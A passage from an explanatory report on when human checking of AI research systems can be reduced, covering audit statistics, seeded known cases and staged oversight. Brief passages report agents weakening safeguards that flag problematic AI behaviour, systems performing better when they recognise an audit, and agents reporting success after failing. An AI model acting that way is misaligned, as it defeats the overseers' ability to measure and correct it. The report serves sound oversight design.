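A wrong rejection can also mislead, and it is harder to discover than a wrong acceptance because nobody does further work on a rejected hypothesis that might reveal the error. Of the 1,000 hypotheses in the example, 100 are true. Opus under the 5 percent rule rejects 928, including 55 that are true. GPT-6.1 Sol, which detected only 6 percent of real signals under the same rule, would reject 994, including 94 that are true. A hypothesis that Sol rejects still has a 9.5 percent chance of being true, compared with 10 percent before the test. Listing it simply as "rejected" in a database would therefore mislead readers, because the rejection gives almost no information about whether it is true.

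Each rejection therefore needs its own entry, with:

- the hypothesis and the data used to test it;
- the rule that it failed, and the measured result;
- the size of effect that the test would probably have detected;
- whether the evidence counted against the hypothesis, was too weak to decide, or never existed because the system abandoned the test;
- what new evidence would reopen the question.

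The batch-size test required a fall of 0.02, so its entry should note that a real gain of 0.01 would fail the test about 84 percent of the time. A later agent could then see that the test ruled out a large gain but not a small one.

Unrecorded failures also waste knowledge. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a machine learning model trained on previously unpublished failed experiments predicted conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did. They also ran an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers tended to propose similar hypotheses. Different research systems may therefore repeat the same failed tests if nobody shares the results. But sharing one wrong rejection could lead all of them to abandon a good idea. Including the details of the test lets other systems judge how much weight to give the rejection.

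Human scientists have also rejected correct findings. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which established theory ruled out for crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the result for years, but it was correct, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have dismissed the pattern too. Because the observation was on record, others could return to it.

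The person responsible for accepted findings should also be responsible for rejected ones, especially when the rejected hypothesis is a warning of harm. If a system tests whether a compound damages the liver, misses a real effect and records the hypothesis as false, a company may give the compound to volunteers. The operator should be able to show how large an effect the test could have detected, and should have told the company this before the trial began.

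## Deciding when routine human checking can stop

An operator who wants to stop routine human checking needs to know how often the research system's accepted claims are wrong, and what error rate would make it worth checking them all. The operator has to measure the actual error rate, while the tolerable rate depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

### Estimating the error rate by random audit

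An audit is a thorough check of a random sample of claims. To get a usable estimate, the operator should:

1. define an error in advance, for example as a claim that goes beyond what its data support;
2. let the system finish a batch of claims, then have a program outside its control draw the sample;
3. mix accepted and rejected claims, so that the auditors cannot tell which verdict the system reached;
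4. fix the number of audits beforehand and report every error.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen accepted claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*. So 100 audits that find no errors show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. The table gives the number of audits needed to show that the rate is below a chosen limit.

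| Limit on the error rate | Audits needed if none finds an error | If one does | If two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Two errors in 300 audits amount to a measured rate of 0.7 percent, but the upper bound is about 2.1 percent.

Extending a failed series of audits raises the chance of wrongly passing the system. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1 percent, and the operator plans 299 audits but continues to 473 if one error turns up. The chance of a wrong pass rises from 5 to 7.6 percent, and each further extension adds to it. A good system can also fail. One with an error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 audits without an error, so its operator should plan a larger series that allows for a few errors.

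These figures assume that errors are unrelated, but claims from one project often share a script or a dataset. Suppose 300 audited claims come from 30 projects with ten claims each, and errors within a project have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula that Kohli applied to AI judges, ten such claims carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The 300 audits then count as about 81, and even if they find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3.7 percent instead of 1 percent. The same number of audits is therefore more informative when spread across more projects.

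### Auditors who miss errors, and claims the system rejected

If auditors catch only a share *s* of the errors in the findings they check, the operator has to divide the upper bound on the error rate by *s*. With auditors who catch 70 percent, 299 clean audits show an error rate below 1.4 percent, and 427 clean audits are needed to show a rate below 1 percent.

The operator can estimate *s* by planting errors in some of the audited claims. If the auditors catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70 percent, but the true share could be as low as 58 percent. A cautious operator would use the lower figure and require about 520 clean audits. Because this calculation combines two 95 percent bounds, the operator can be only 90 percent confident that both hold.

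Auditors may also mistake correct claims for errors. If they flag a share *m* of all audited claims and a share *f* of the correct ones, the error rate is

*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If a check flags 4 percent of all claims, wrongly flags 2 percent of correct claims and catches 70 percent of errors, then about 2.9 percent of claims are wrong. A second, closer look at each flagged claim can remove most of the false alarms, which is usually simpler than correcting the estimate for them.

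An audit of accepted claims alone would favour a system that rejects almost everything. In the earlier example, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 928 of 1,000 hypotheses under the 5 percent rule, and 55 of those 928 were true. A perfect audit of 300 rejections would find about 18 true hypotheses. Scaling up to all 928 rejections gives an estimate of about 56 missed, compared with 45 correctly accepted, so the operator would learn that the system detects fewer than half of the real effects. The auditors need a stronger test than the one the rejected hypotheses failed, usually with more data, because otherwise they will miss the same weak effects.

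### Seeding the stream with known cases

The operator can also mix in some claims already known to be sound and others known to be flawed. The system's verdicts on these show how often it accepts flawed claims and rejects sound ones, and nobody has to investigate them afterwards.

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, describes a calibration protocol of this kind for AI models that evaluate scientific results. It starts with a laboratory result that a person has verified, and adds copies that each change one fact. Each case gets its own conversation with three requests:

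- a routine request to calculate the result and evaluate it;
- a question about whether the model is sure, because a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, with no new evidence;
- a request to go through the data line by line and point out anything impossible or inconsistent.

In July 2026, Lavinda used the free version of ChatGPT to try the protocol on a student experiment that makes adipic acid from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide.

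| Request | Altered cases in which the model found the error | Response to the sound case |
|---|---|---|
| Routine evaluation | 3 of 5 | Correct yield, result accepted |
| Teaching assistant's doubt | 5 of 5 | Correct yield, but some unsupported doubts |
| Line-by-line audit | 5 of 5 | Accepted, but melting point called "almost too good" |

In one of the two cases the model missed at first, the amount of cyclohexene was given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. The model accepted this, concluded that the hydrogen peroxide would run out first, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2 percent. After the second request it recognised the wrong unit but kept its answer of 51.2 percent, although the correct yield was about 55.5 percent. Finding an error and correcting it therefore need separate scores.

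The demonstration was exploratory. Lavinda ran each case once and scored the answers alone, knowing which cases had errors, and some of the altered copies contained more than one change. Catching the error in three of five cases is compatible with a true detection rate from 15 to 95 percent, and one sound case is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The second request combined a new turn, a recheck and an appeal to authority, so the results don't show which of them helped.

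A research system needs to be tested on many more cases. If it catches 90 of 100 flawed claims, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 82 to 95 percent. The seeded cases should resemble the system's ordinary work in format and difficulty. The operator has to remove them from the record before another experiment builds on them.

### When a check is worth its cost

A human check is worth doing when *p* × *d* × *L* > *C*, which is also the rule for deciding whether to repeat an experiment. The table names the four quantities and applies the rule to two invented claims.

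| | Cheap software result | Claim that will guide a clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A change makes an internal script faster | A compound shrinks tumours in mice |
| Chance of error, *p* | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that the check catches it, *d* | 70% | 50% |
| Loss, *L* | $500 to find and undo the change | $20 million for a failed trial |
| Cost of the check, *C* | $100 for an hour of an engineer's time | $50,000 for an independent replication |
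| Expected saving, *p* × *d* × *L* | $7 | $100,000 |
| Decision | Skip the check | Check |

The decision about the script depends on the loss staying small. If hundreds of later experiments used the faster script and a hidden fault would waste $50,000 of computing time, the check would save an expected $700 and be worthwhile.

The operator doesn't need to know *p* and *d* separately, because *p* × *d* is the rate at which checks find errors. Routine checking can stop when the upper bound on that rate is below *C*/*L*. For the script, *C*/*L* is 20 percent, and 14 checks in a row without an error are enough to show a lower rate. For the trial, *C*/*L* is 0.25 percent, and showing a lower rate takes 1,197 checks in a row without an error. Few organisations, if any, will produce that many claims of this kind before the system changes. The operator would therefore have to keep checking even a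 very accurate system, because nobody could show that it was accurate enough. Counting harm to volunteers, which the $20 million leaves out, would lower the limit further.

### What makes an earlier measurement invalid

A new model version requires a new audit, even if the new model is better on average. Liu's one-sentence rule, for example, lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate far more than Claude Opus 5.5's. An operator should stay on one exact version where the provider allows it. Capabilities may also improve faster than evaluators can measure them. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

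Results do not transfer well between domains either. Claude Opus 5, for example, did well on the reproduction benchmark in quantum science but poorly on the one that needed specialised simulation software.

Harder questions can raise the error rate even if the system judges claims as well as before. Suppose it rejects 90 percent of flawed claims and accepts 95 percent of sound ones. If 10 percent of the claims it considers are flawed, about 1.2 percent of those it accepts will be false. If the questions get harder and half of the claims are flawed, the figure rises to 9.5 percent. A random audit would reveal this change, but seeded cases would not, because the system's performance on them would stay the same.

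A system may also behave differently when it recognises an audit. Lavinda's demonstration includes a harmless example, in which the model found every error when a request hinted at one but missed two during a routine evaluation. Tests that ask a system to look for mistakes can therefore overstate how well it works the rest of the time. The operator can avoid this by drawing the audit sample after the system has finished, so that it can't treat the audited claims differently. Seeded cases are more vulnerable because the system sees them while it works. If it does much better on seeded flaws than on comparable flaws in its ordinary work, the operator should stop relying on the seeded figures.

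The system must not be able to change the audit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report from October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Some auditing therefore has to continue after routine checking stops. Suppose a system accepts 200 claims a week, the operator audits ten of them, and the error rate jumps to 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one error within four weeks is 87 percent, if the auditors catch every error in the claims they check. Over those four weeks the system will have accepted about 40 false claims, and the operator will need the provenance record to find whatever depends on them.

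### What agents complete unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, describes how agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention.

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

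Between August 1 and October 18, the estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the mix of tasks changed over the year, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company judged success. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, decided whether a task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could determine the true outcome. This description covers January to July. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the details may differ for the 46 percent figure.

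Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make the measured success rate very misleading. For example, if the classifier could determine the outcome of only 60 of every 100 tasks, and 46 percent of those succeeded, the success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 28 to 68 percent. The omitted tasks are also likely to include those where people find it hardest to tell whether the work is right, and a system that accepts its own findings would have the most difficulty with these.

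A completion rate also differs from the error rate among accepted claims. An agent that completes 46 percent of its tasks and reports the rest as failures would be quite safe to leave unchecked, while one that reports success every time would not be, even if it completed 90 percent. An operator therefore needs to know how often the agent reports success when it has failed.

OpenAI has not let its AI agents decide which findings to accept. In September it wrote that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews.

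Research without a clear measure of success seems to be harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, giving them thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. The agents did the engineering without help, but the paper concluded that they could not yet do research of this kind. Two papers are a small sample, but the result fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents did far better at monitoring than at a more complex kind of coding.

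### What scientists want to keep under human control

Ai2, an institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* groups what they need in order to trust an agent under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. In practice, they wanted people to keep control of several things:

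- **Verification.** Several compared AI answers with the original publications. Researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened.
- **The choice of tasks.** They thought scientists should help decide what agents do, how they work and how anyone evaluates them.
- **Responsibility.** Someone has to verify a finding and stand behind it.
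- **Sensitive material.** Some wanted strict limits on access to data about people who take part in studies, and had doubts about using AI to review another person's unpublished work.

The scientists disagreed on where the limit lies. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Ai2 calls the study exploratory and does not present it as a survey of scientific opinion. All 17 scientists came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys.

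A low error rate would resolve only some of these concerns. It would not show whether an agent read confidential files, or whether a young scientist learned enough from the work to judge the next result.

Scientists who use AI don't seem to question every output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, so the true share could be higher. The pattern resembles the cost rule, in that people check more often where they expect more mistakes.

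### Removing checks in stages

The main argument for removing checks is that people cannot keep up. The research system FARS wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. At one working day per paper, a single reviewer would need 33 weeks to check them. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) proposes software that directs reviewers to the papers that most need attention, based on automated review scores, recurring weaknesses and novelty. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it can't replace a random audit. A flawed paper that scores well in automated review may never reach a person, and the errors found in a sample chosen this way do not show how common errors are overall.

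There are also good arguments for keeping the checks. Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, questions whether science needs autonomous research tools and warns that they may do more harm than slower research led by people. Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists who use research agents have an obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate them, but leave the details to future research. A fault in a research system can also affect every claim it accepts until someone notices, whereas a person's mistake usually affects only a few results.

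Fields differ in how well claims can be checked without a person and in how serious a mistake would be, so neither side is right for every field.

| Field | What could replace a check of every claim | What people should keep checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | Independent proof checkers | Whether each new statement means what it should |
| Software and model training | Locked tests, replication with new data and a random audit | Claims that go beyond what the test measured |
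| Laboratory science | Two assays based on different principles, for familiar kinds of claim | Interpretation, and any new kind of claim |
| Analysis of existing data | Nothing reliable yet | Every finding that will guide a decision |
| Clinical research | Nothing yet | Every claim that could affect a patient |

The case for dropping routine human checks is strongest in mathematics, but only where the proof is formal. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on October 6, 2026, many of them with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof checker would reject an argument that depends on such an error, but an informal proof still needs a human reader.

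In software, results are plentiful enough for an operator to collect 299 audits within weeks, and most mistakes are easy to undo. A laboratory that tests 20 claims a week would have to audit every claim for 15 weeks to reach that number, and the model might change in the meantime. When the system analyzes existing data, passing an audit may not show that its conclusions are right. In the study by Miao and colleagues, human experts passed most of the reports they read, although agents with opposing views had reached different results from the same data.

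Where removal is justified, an operator can proceed in stages:

1. The system records its own verdict on every claim, but a person still checks each one and decides. Every check then also serves as an audit.
2. Once the upper bound is below *C*/*L* for one kind of claim, the system accepts those claims itself, and people check a random half of them.
3. If the bound holds, the operator reduces the sample to a few percent, but people continue to check every claim with an unusually high loss.
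4. A new model, a new domain or a bound that rises above the limit returns that kind of claim to the first stage.

The third stage (autonomy level L3) still depends on people who can do the work well enough to audit it. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills to teach future students. An operator who cuts human checking to a few percent should have the same auditors do some complete analyses themselves and keep measuring how many planted errors they catch.
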